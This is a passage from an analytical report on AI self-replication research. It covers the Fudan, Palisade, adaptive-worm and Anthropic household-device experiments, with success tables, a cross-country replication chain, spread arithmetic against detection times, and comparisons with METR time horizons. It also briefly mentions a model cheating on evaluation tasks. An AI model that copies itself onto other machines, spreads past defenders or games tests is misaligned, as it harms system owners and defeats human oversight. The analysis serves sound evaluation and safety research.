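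Since late 2024, several research groups have run the whole sequence. Their headline success rates range from 0% to 90%, but the groups gave their systems very different amounts of help. An evaluator can't interpret any of these rates without knowing how the system got access to the second machine and whose weights ended up on it. The researchers also set the systems up to replicate, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a system would try.

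### The "red line" dispute

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. International statements on AI safety often list self-replication among the few things AI systems should never do. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes how the researchers put two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, each in a harness that let it operate the computer it was running on. In one scenario, the system had to copy itself before somebody shut it down. In another, it had to make a copy that would then copy itself.

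Over ten trials, the Llama system produced a separate working copy five times and the Qwen system nine times. The agents often got around obstacles, such as missing files and conflicting software, without help. In a 2025 follow-up, the same group, Pan and colleagues, reported a 70% success rate for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had direct access to the target (cited in Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

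Critics replied that this fell short of METR's threshold for ARA. The systems already had the computing power, the files and permission to use them, and nobody was trying to stop them. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades under worse conditions. The agents did show some of the adaptation that the definition of ARA requires, since they noticed errors and changed their approach. But of the four parts of Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 list, the experiments covered only installing a copy and part of recognising a failing strategy. They left out making money and obtaining computing power.

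Even if the Fudan results are right, an evaluator can learn little from giving the same test to a newer model. Neither of the systems tested was among the strongest of its day. If a middling model from 2024 passes nine times out of ten, nearly every leading model should pass too, including any that could not replicate outside the test. A pass therefore barely changes the odds that a model can replicate in the real world. A failure would be more informative but should be very rare.

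The leading models of 2025 were much stronger, but AISI found that they struggled to replicate onto new computing power. This is most likely because AISI set them a harder task. A claim that a model can or can't copy itself is therefore useful only if it specifies the conditions.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a much harder test. An agent had to break into another machine, copy a model and its harness there, start the model and get it to respond. Air and colleagues divided the task into eight milestones, four for getting in and four for installing the copy. They ran over 1,000 trials, varying the instructions, the targets and the software set-up.

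The agents still received a good deal of help. The instructions named the target machine, which ran a web application with a single, easily exploited weakness and no defences. The machine stored login details where a successful attacker would find them, and it had suitable graphics processors and enough disk space for the model. No human intervened once a run had started.

| Model | Weights it had to install | Runs | Refused | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
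|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
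| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Excluding refusals makes sense for a test of ability, but it can distort the comparison. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs, and Palisade varied how it presented the task. If the model refused more often under some versions of the instructions than others, the 36 remaining runs are not a fair sample of all 82. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between those two, though it could explain the difference between Qwen3.6-27B and the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

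The milestones show where runs failed. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but copied the weights to it in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Claude Opus 4.5 also took control every time it didn't refuse. It started the copy on the target in 26 of 37 runs, but the copy responded in only 6. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and finished 29. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs and never produced a working copy.

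The three Claude models would therefore have scored equally on a hacking test of this difficulty. All of the improvement from 6% to 81% came in the second half, which required installing and running a large model on an unfamiliar machine. AISI had found the same weakness in its component tests in 2025. Progress on installation also matters for a system that rents its servers, since it would still have to install itself on them.

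Some of the failures may reflect the set-up more than the models. When an open-weight model failed after handing over to the agent meant to install the copy, it was usually because the agent had exceeded the amount of text it could take in at once or the transfer had timed out. Air and colleagues distinguish these causes from limits of ability, which is only partly convincing, because a self-copying system would have to manage long transfers and its own limited memory. But a better harness or longer time limits could fix such failures without changing the model. A low score in this test is therefore weak evidence that the same weights would fail with a better harness.

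### Whose copy is it?

Outsiders use Claude and GPT through their developers' servers, without access to the weights. Palisade therefore asked these models to install Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights Palisade had placed on the starting machine. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is how often it could set up another company's model on a machine it had broken into. This is a large part of what Claude would have to do to replicate, but it did not copy itself.

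This matters most when the copy tries to replicate in turn. If Claude Opus 4.6 installs a copy of Qwen3.5-122B and that copy tries the same task, the chance that both succeed is about 0.81 × 0.19, or 15%. If Claude could install itself and its copy were as capable as the original, the chance would be 0.81², or 66%. But Claude would first have to obtain its own weights, and Air and colleagues point out that the most capable models may need specialised equipment and far more hardware to run.

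The paper also presents Qwen3.6-27B as matching GPT-5.4 because both succeeded 33% of the time, but their tasks differed. GPT-5.4 handled the break-in and the installation in one session and had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes. The Qwen system split the work between two agents, used a different harness and copied a smaller model. The Qwen result does show that a model small enough for a single data-centre graphics processor can complete the whole sequence with its own weights, at least against easy targets.

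In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the starting machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. It was a sensible way to finish the task, but it works only for models whose weights are already public, so it would not be a reliable way for a stolen or leaked model to replicate.

### Copies that make copies

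A system that can copy itself once might produce a copy too badly configured to do the same. To test this, Palisade saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B, started the copy there and gave it a new target with a different weakness. Palisade then repeated the procedure for a third round. The rates below exclude refusals.

| Round | Took control of the target | Working copy | Working copy, once in control |
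|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 30% |
| Second | 107 of 114 (94%) | 10 of 114 (9%) | 9% |
| Third | 90 of 94 (96%) | 6 of 94 (6%) | 7% |

The copies broke in at least as often as the original, though the targets differed between rounds. They were much worse at installing a further copy, possibly because each agent left the machine slightly harder for the next to work with. A component test that starts from a clean machine could not reveal this effect. If each generation had a single attempt, the chance of getting through all three rounds at these rates would be about 0.1%.

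Palisade also ran a chain on four cloud machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine, and the model and its copies then took over the other three in turn. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human involved, and Palisade stopped it there. On each machine, the next target was already set up under the name used in the instruction.

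This is the first experiment to show that a chain is possible on ordinary rented machines, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed. At the model's 33% success rate in the main experiment, three successes in a row should happen about once in 27 tries. The run may have been lucky, or the conditions may have been easier.

### Criticism of the test network

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the study was valuable and probably the first to show an AI model exploiting a weakness to copy itself onto a new server. But he expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new machine would be very easy to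 notice.

Air and colleagues concede much of this, including that their targets lacked the defences of real systems and that real web applications rarely expose login details in the same way. They reply that they mainly set out to study what happens after a successful break-in, and that other researchers are finding that models are getting better at break-ins. They also argue that large transfers of model files are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a system taking 30 to 60 minutes per copy could spread faster than staff could respond.

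Both sides could be right about whether the transfer would be noticed, because networks differ. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour means sending about 33 megabytes per second, which would stand out in an ordinary office. But most machines in an ordinary office couldn't run the model. The suitable targets are servers with powerful graphics processors, and their owners are more likely than most to move files of that size. Palisade didn't test whether those owners would notice another transfer, which would depend on how closely they check.

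O'Reilly's objection is strong if the 81% is read as a forecast, because the true rate against a monitored company could be close to zero. It applies much less to the comparison between models, since the Claude and GPT models all attacked the same weak target. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Casanova-Mazet, a commentator who considered the trajectory the new part of the result: within a year, the rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The targets stayed the same, so their weakness can't explain a rise that large. However, the comparison ends with closed models released by March 2026, and because one model already scores 81%, the test has little room left to measure improvement in its successors.

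### A worm loose for a week

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack for each machine it encounters.

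The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. All had weaknesses common on real company networks. The worm started on one machine and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times and scored three stages.

| Stage | Average over 15 runs | Share of 33 machines |
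|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 weaknesses | Not applicable |
| Gained elevated access | 23.1 machines | 70% |
| Installed a copy of the worm | 20.4 machines | 62% |

The paper gives the second share as 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 out of the 31.3 weaknesses found. The longest line of descent averaged about five generations across runs, with a maximum of seven.

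The worm installed a copy on about 88% of the machines it broke into, compared with only 6% for Claude Opus 4 in Palisade's test. But not every copy includes its own model. The worm installs the model on machines with a suitable graphics processor. On weaker machines it installs only the surrounding software, which sends queries to a model on another captured machine. Those copies extend the worm's reach, but they stop working if they lose contact with every machine that runs the model. The 62% therefore measures how far the worm spread, and the share of machines that could keep running the worm on their own must be lower.

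Guan and colleagues' harness handled much more of the task than Palisade's did. They report that models small enough to run on one graphics processor repeat failed attacks, forget login details they found earlier, and write faulty code. Earlier studies had dismissed such models as too weak to be dangerous. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so they built a harness that supplied relevant information at each step and recorded what the worm had learned. They conclude that good support can make up for a surprising amount of what a small model lacks.

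A model that fails with a plain harness might succeed with a better one. Kinniment and colleagues expected in 2023 that harnesses would improve, and the worm is a clear case of how much that can matter. But the worm's designers contributed so much that the result is harder to interpret as a measurement of the model.

The experiment provides better evidence of adaptation than Palisade's because the worm wasn't limited to attacks that the model had already learned. It used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended.

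### Why unreliable copies can still spread

End-to-end success rates usually describe one agent making one attempt, but a spreading system could make many. The first copy is much harder to get than later ones because only one agent is trying. An agent that succeeds 19% of the time has an 81% chance of failing on a single attempt, but if ten copies each make one attempt and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%.

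Whether the number of copies then grows depends on how many attempts each copy can make before somebody removes it. If a copy makes n attempts on suitable machines and each succeeds with probability p, it produces np new copies on average. The population tends to grow if np is above 1 and to die out if np is below 1.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed to leave one successor on average |
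|---|---|
| 6% | About 17 |
| 19% | About 5 |
| 33% | 3 |
| 81% | Between 1 and 2 |

At an hour per attempt, a copy with a 6% success rate would need about 17 hours on average to replicate once. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that found companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. So a system that scored 6% could still spread if it could find plenty of weak machines and its failures went unnoticed. If a security team removed each copy after its first failed attempt, a copy would leave about 0.06 successors on average at a 6% success rate and about 0.5 at 33%, so the population would die out. At 81%, a copy would still leave about four.

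Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so their attempts are not fully independent. The arithmetic works best on a varied network, such as the one Guan and colleagues built, where some machines happen to suit the model.

### Small devices and a large helper

The worm and the Palisade agents needed at least one powerful graphics processor. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether a self-copying system could run on cheap household devices instead of in data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested two parts of this separately in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

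The first was getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters set up a working model on 8 of 9 types of machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. An agent may need many such replies to complete one attack. Zhou and Freeman expect that such a system might take days to double in number.

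The second part was spreading across a network. The researchers used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and left access to each one open, so the agent didn't have to break in. It had to transfer the files to each machine, get a model running there and move on to the next. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

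But GLM-5.2 is far too large for such devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each machine. Claude and GPT also installed a different model, instead of copies of themselves, in Palisade's tests.

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Results like this justify end-to-end tests, because an evaluator who looked only at the separate steps might have judged these models close to replicating. However, occasional failures on separate steps would also add up over a long sequence, so the result doesn't prove that combining steps is a distinct skill. To test whether it is, researchers would have to compare the success rate on the whole sequence with the rate predicted from the scores on separate steps.

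Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't manage to do so usefully. The article concludes that no tested model was both capable enough to spread reliably and small enough to run on the devices, so the threat doesn't yet apply in practice. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of the year.

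News coverage of the announcement included the main qualifications. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* added that Anthropic itself said the experiments had not shown a rogue system spreading by itself across real household devices.

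### From test networks to the world

Air and colleagues think that finding targets is probably the main obstacle to real-world replication. Their agents knew which machine to attack, and that machine could run the model. On the open internet, a system would have to find servers that it could reach and break into and that had suitable graphics processors, which only a small fraction of servers have. Smaller models could run on more machines. Guan and colleagues' worm had to work out how to attack each machine, but only on a closed network of 33 machines that the researchers had made vulnerable.

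Success rates may also drop sharply when the agent has to gain access itself. Irregular, a security company, tested GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series as GLM-5.2, on 13 simulated attacks that required many dependent steps. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed only three of them at least once, even though it didn't have to install a copy of anything. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. The gap between this and GLM-5.2's result of 39 machines out of 40 gives some idea of how much the earlier result depended on Anthropic leaving access open, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

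Neither test shows how a model would do against people who notice an intruder and respond. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no tools for hiding and didn't instruct it to cover its tracks. That was a responsible choice, but it means they measured spread without concealment. A worm that tried to hide might last longer against defenders but move more slowly, and their results can't show which effect would be larger.

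The systems in these experiments also never had to pay for anything. The researchers provided the first machine, and the systems took over others or were given access to them. A system that steals computing power has no server bill, so not every replicating system would need to earn money. But a system that rents servers has to deal with identity checks and payment controls, while one that steals them has to deal with security teams. Success on one route therefore doesn't predict success on the other, except at installing the copy, which both require. The component tests are still the better evidence on renting, though they use simplified versions of the real steps.

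Finally, the experiments were short compared with the weeks or months a rogue system would have to last. Palisade stopped its chain after less than three hours, and each run of the worm lasted a week. A copy with a 5% chance of being shut down each day has about a 70% chance of lasting a week, but only a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. A group of copies can outlive its members if it replaces them quickly enough. Over a month, however, owners would also repair weaknesses and disconnect infected machines, leaving fewer easy targets. To measure that effect, researchers would need a network that defenders change during the test.

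## Comparing replication scores with time horizons on the same models

In Palisade's break-in test, Air and colleagues gave six closed models the same target, the same harness and the same weights to install. METR has published time horizons for five of these models and for a close relative of the sixth. Comparing the two sets of figures gives some idea of whether an evaluator could have predicted how well a model would replicate from its time horizon. Neither group appears to have published this comparison, so the pairing, correlations and probabilities below are this report's own, based on their figures.

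### The paired scores

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Working copies, excluding refusals | Horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) | 2 of 36 (6%) | Before METR's correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 0 of 47 (0%) | Before METR's correction |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | None. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 0 of 85 (0%) | Before the correction, on the older task set |
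| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4 h) | 6 of 37 (16%) | Corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 60.6 h) | 29 of 36 (81%) | Corrected |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | about 5.7 h (3.1 to 12.8 h) | 12 of 36 (33%) | Corrected |

The horizons for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which predates the March 2026 correction to METR's fitting procedure. The earlier procedure penalised steep curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, some of which the correction lowered by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon would have to fall by more than half to drop below Claude Opus 4's, so the correction shouldn't change their order.

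Smith's figure of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 looks sound. METR added the model to its list in April, after the correction, and Metavert's copy of METR's data file gives the same number.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

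Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The first comparison covers Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4 has the shortest horizon but the second-lowest replication rate, and GPT-5 has the second-shortest horizon but the lowest rate. Each of the other two models has the same rank on both measures. The sum of d² is therefore 2, and with n = 4, ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

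With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.8 would arise by chance one time in six. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those give a correlation that high, namely the perfect match and the three orders that differ from it by a single swap of neighbours.

| Models included | Correlation of horizon with replication rate | Chance of an order at least this close | Correlation of release date with replication rate |
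|---|---|---|---|
| The four above | 0.80 | 1 in 6 | 0.60 |
| Five, adding Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.90 | 1 in 24 | 0.80 |
| Six, adding GPT-5.1 with its relative's horizon | 0.81 | 1 in 28 | 0.69 |

With all six models included, chance is a less likely explanation, but the result relies on a borrowed horizon for GPT-5.1. The one reversal among the first four models gives an evaluator very little information, because the horizon intervals for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 overlap and the two models produced only two working copies between them in 83 runs. If they were equally good at replicating, there would be about a 19% chance that both copies came from Claude Opus 4.

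The order of the horizons is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are only about 16% apart, and one of the time-horizon paper's main authors writes in a METR note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above another. Swapping those two would lower the five-model correlation from 0.9 to 0.8. Counting GPT-5.4's cheating as success would also lower it to 0.8, because GPT-5.4's horizon would rise to about 13 hours and pass Claude Opus 4.6's, assuming Claude Opus 4.6's score stays the same under that rule. Claude Opus 4.6 does keep first place when METR leaves out all publicly available tasks, although its horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes.

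A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. In Metavert's copy of the data, the 80% horizons are 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, 54 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their replication rates follow the same order, at 16%, 33% and 81%, but an evaluator who saw only the 80% horizons would have had little reason to expect such a large jump.

### Why rising together proves little

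AISI's average replication score rose from under 5% to above 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025. Over roughly the same period, METR's 50% horizon for leading models rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. Because both rose, the two measures would look strongly related on a graph, as would almost any two abilities that developers were improving during those years.

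Palisade's results have the same problem. Across the five models with their own METR horizons, replication rate has a correlation of 0.8 with release date and 0.9 with horizon. The difference comes entirely from how release date and horizon order one pair of models. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Claude Opus 4.6 but has a shorter horizon and a lower replication rate.

Two abilities can start improving faster at the same time without one depending on the other, because a new training method can improve both. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. It notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts).

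Even when two measures correlate highly over several years, one can also be a poor predictor of the other for models released close together. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI's index accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's horizons. Yet for models released in November and December 2025, the index predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert gives 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, and describes Gemini 3 as scoring significantly lower than both. If these second-hand figures are right, the index predicted the longest horizon for the model that had the shortest. The index and the horizons are both general measures, so if horizons misranked the replication scores of models released within a few months of each other, that would not by itself show that replication is a distinct capability.

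### Comparing models of the same period

The informative comparisons are between models released at about the same time, because the shared trend can affect them only slightly. Palisade's data contain three such pairs.

- In February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer horizon than GPT-5.4 and a higher replication rate.
- In November 2025, the same was true of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, if GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a fair substitute for the latter.
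- In mid-2025, GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 but a lower replication rate.

The model with the longer horizon is therefore the better replicator in two of the three pairs. Tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time. The two successes are still some evidence, because the differences in replication rate are too large to be luck. If Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were equally good, for example, all six of their working copies would come from Claude less than one time in a thousand. The one failure, between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, could easily be luck. So the evidence leans towards the general-competence view, but it comes from only two pairs. In both, an Anthropic model beat an OpenAI one, so something else the two companies do differently could explain the results.

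Models with equal horizons would be an even better test of the two views. The closest pair is Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4.9 hours and a replication rate of 16%, and GPT-5.4, with a horizon of 5.7 hours and a rate of 33%. With so few runs, a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten between two equally capable models. Palisade would have needed roughly 100 runs of each model to have a good chance of confirming a real difference that large.

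### What else could explain a departure

If a model did clearly better or worse at replication than expected from its time horizon, an evaluator would have to rule out several simpler explanations before concluding that replication is a distinct capability.

The result may depend on one awkward step. The table below lists the six models from shortest to longest time horizon, with the share of runs, excluding refusals, that reached each of three stages.

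| Model | Copied the weights | Started the model | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 (relative's horizon) | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| **Correlation with horizon** | **0.94** | **0.71** | **0.81** |

GPT-5 copied the weights about twice as often as Claude Opus 4, as its longer time horizon would suggest. But it then failed to start the model in all 20 runs that got that far, and GPT-5.1 failed in 21 of 22. Claude Opus 4.5 usually got stuck at the next step, getting a response from the model, whereas GPT-5.4 got a response every time it started the model.

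This fits the weakest-step argument for the distinct-capability view. But METR's own software tasks show much the same pattern, since GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks close to its horizon and always failed on others. Palisade tested the closed models on only one target, with one model to install, so each of their percentages is in effect a score on a single task, no matter how many runs it includes. METR's horizon might predict the success rate on one of METR's own long tasks no better than it predicts the rate on Palisade's task.

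Refusals are another possible explanation, especially for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all of those runs would have failed, to 71%, if all would have succeeded. The same calculation gives 14% to 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, so refusals alone could explain the gap between those two models. They can't explain Claude Opus 4.6's lead, because its lowest possible rate (73%) is above the highest possible rate for GPT-5.4.

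The harness can also favour one model over another. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, whereas Palisade gave all six closed models the same simple one. A model that needs a particular harness to do well would therefore look weaker in Palisade's test than its horizon suggests. When METR ran the same tasks on new evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and OpenAI's o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude's horizon went from 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as o3's, though the models were the same. Some of that change was chance, but METR found that o3 really did score higher with the old software.

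Special training in cybersecurity might help a model break in more often than its general ability would suggest. It can't explain much of the spread among the six closed models, because each took control of the target in at least 91% of the runs it didn't refuse. The size of the weights can't explain much of it either, because all six installed the same weights. Both factors do matter for the smaller open-weight models.

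### The case of Qwen3.6-27B

Qwen3.6-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, made a working copy in 33% of its runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4. This would be surprising if Qwen3.6-27B had a much shorter time horizon, which seems likely. But METR's list, last updated in May, has no horizon for Qwen3.6-27B, and without a general score for both models, evaluators can't tell how much their replication rates should have differed.

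The two models also reached 33% in different ways. Qwen3.6-27B took control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and finished 16 of those 28 (57%). GPT-5.4 took control in 34 of 36 and finished 12 (35%). Qwen3.6-27B was worse at breaking in and apparently better at installing, but it also had the easier installation, so the equal scores are not good evidence of equal ability. To find out whether Qwen3.6-27B does better than its general ability suggests, researchers could run it on METR's tasks and have GPT-5.4 install the same small model with the same two-agent harness.

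### Whether a cyber score would predict better

Air and colleagues divide the ability to self-replicate into hacking and copying. They expect stronger models with better harnesses to manage harder break-ins and more complex installations. If they are right, an evaluator might predict replication better from a cyber score than from a general time horizon, because the cyber score measures hacking directly.

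Palisade's own results don't support this for easy targets. Across the six closed models, the rate of taking control correlates at only 0.29 with the rate of making a working copy. All six were so good at breaking in that the small differences between them carried almost no information.

A harder cyber test might do better, but the published scores don't cover enough of the same models to find out. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists results for AISI's seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. Claude Opus 4.6 came first among seven models with an average of 0.1 steps when each attempt could use 10 million tokens, and first among five with 1.4 steps at 100 million. It also leads Palisade's test and has the longest horizon of the six, so either measure would have predicted its first place. The scores at 10 million tokens can hardly separate the other models,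 since even the best model averaged only 0.1 steps.

The Lyptus study gives a slight reason to prefer the general horizon to a cyber-specific one. It found similar cyber horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Palisade didn't test GPT-5.3-Codex, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, replicated less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. If GPT-5.4 is at least as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex, METR's general horizon predicted a gap that a cyber score would not have.

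This makes sense given where the runs failed. Getting a large model running on an unfamiliar server is machine-learning engineering, which METR's tasks cover well. Against a well-defended target, many more attempts would fail at the break-in, and a cyber score could become the better predictor. The best predictor may therefore depend on the replication test.

### A study that would settle the question

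A decisive study would carry out the test and retest proposed earlier, with more models and more predictors. It could work as follows:

1. Choose about 30 models released within six months of each other. They should include small and open-weight models, so that ability varies widely while release date does not.
2. Build at least ten replication tasks with different targets, obstacles and models to install. Run each model ten times on each, for 100 runs per model, with the same choice of harnesses for all.
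3. Remove refusals as far as possible, instead of discarding refused runs afterwards. Developers could supply suitable versions of their models. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer built-in restrictions.
4. Measure a general horizon and a cyber horizon for every model, and record its release date.
5. Predict each model's replication scores from its general horizon. Then see how much the predictions improve with the cyber horizon, and how much with an equal number of extra general tasks.

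The number of models matters more than the number of runs. Researchers could split the replication tasks into two halves and calculate, for each half, how far each model scores above or below its prediction. If replication is a distinct capability, these differences should be correlated between the halves. With 30 models, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With 15, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.7 or higher. The main constraint would be the number of models with measured general time horizons, because by January 2026 METR had measured only 14 on its enlarged task set.

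The study would also need a standard for how large an error is surprising, since a horizon never predicts any group of tasks perfectly. METR already measures such errors by removing one family of similar tasks from the data, fitting a model's curve to the rest, and checking how well the curve predicts the scores on the missing family. Researchers could do the same with the replication tasks and compare the errors. If the horizon predicted the replication tasks about as well as it predicts ordinary families, the result would support the general-competence view. If the errors were much larger, and the same models stood out on both halves, the distinct-capability view would be right, at least for those tasks. If the errors disappeared once the cyber horizon was included, evaluators could use a cyber test instead of a replication test.

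Nobody seems to have published a study like this, and the strongest models would be the hardest to include. Their scores on Palisade's easy target are too close to the maximum to distinguish them well, and METR has no robust time-horizon estimate for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could start with weaker models, for which both measures still work, but they would have to assume that the relationship also holds for stronger ones.

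## Deciding when a dedicated test is worth its cost

Evaluators don't yet know how well a time horizon predicts replication scores, so they have to choose their tests under that uncertainty. Many already have a model's horizon for free, because METR publishes it. For them, a replication test is worth running if

chance that the result changes a decision × value of the better decision > cost of the test

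Suppose a test's result has a 10% chance of changing how a developer secures a model, and that the change would prevent $5 million of harm on average. The test is then worth running if it costs less than $500,000. Nobody can estimate the harm from a rogue AI system that precisely, but evaluators can estimate the test's cost somewhat better.

### What each kind of test costs

General benchmarks are expensive to build. One of the main authors on METR's time-horizon paper calls both writing the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and says the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. That still took 2,529 hours of timed human work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the timing alone would cost about $250,000.

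Longer tasks cost much more. Timing three people on each of 30 new 40-hour tasks would require 3,600 hours, or $360,000 at the same rate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 tasks in each range of lengths. Timing one person on each task in the eight-hour range would then take 2,400 hours, nearly as many as the whole original collection took.

Evaluators running a replication test only have to check whether the copy works, and don't need to know how long a person would take. The test also needs fewer tasks than a task-horizon benchmark. Palisade compared six closed models on a single target, although one target is too few to show how a model would do on others.

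Computing is a smaller cost for both kinds of test, at least with a cheap model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that used 100 million tokens, the larger of the limits in AISI's cyber-range results, would cost at most $440, and ten attempts at most $4,400. Equipment can be cheap too. The 15 television boxes in Anthropic's experiment cost about $825 in total.

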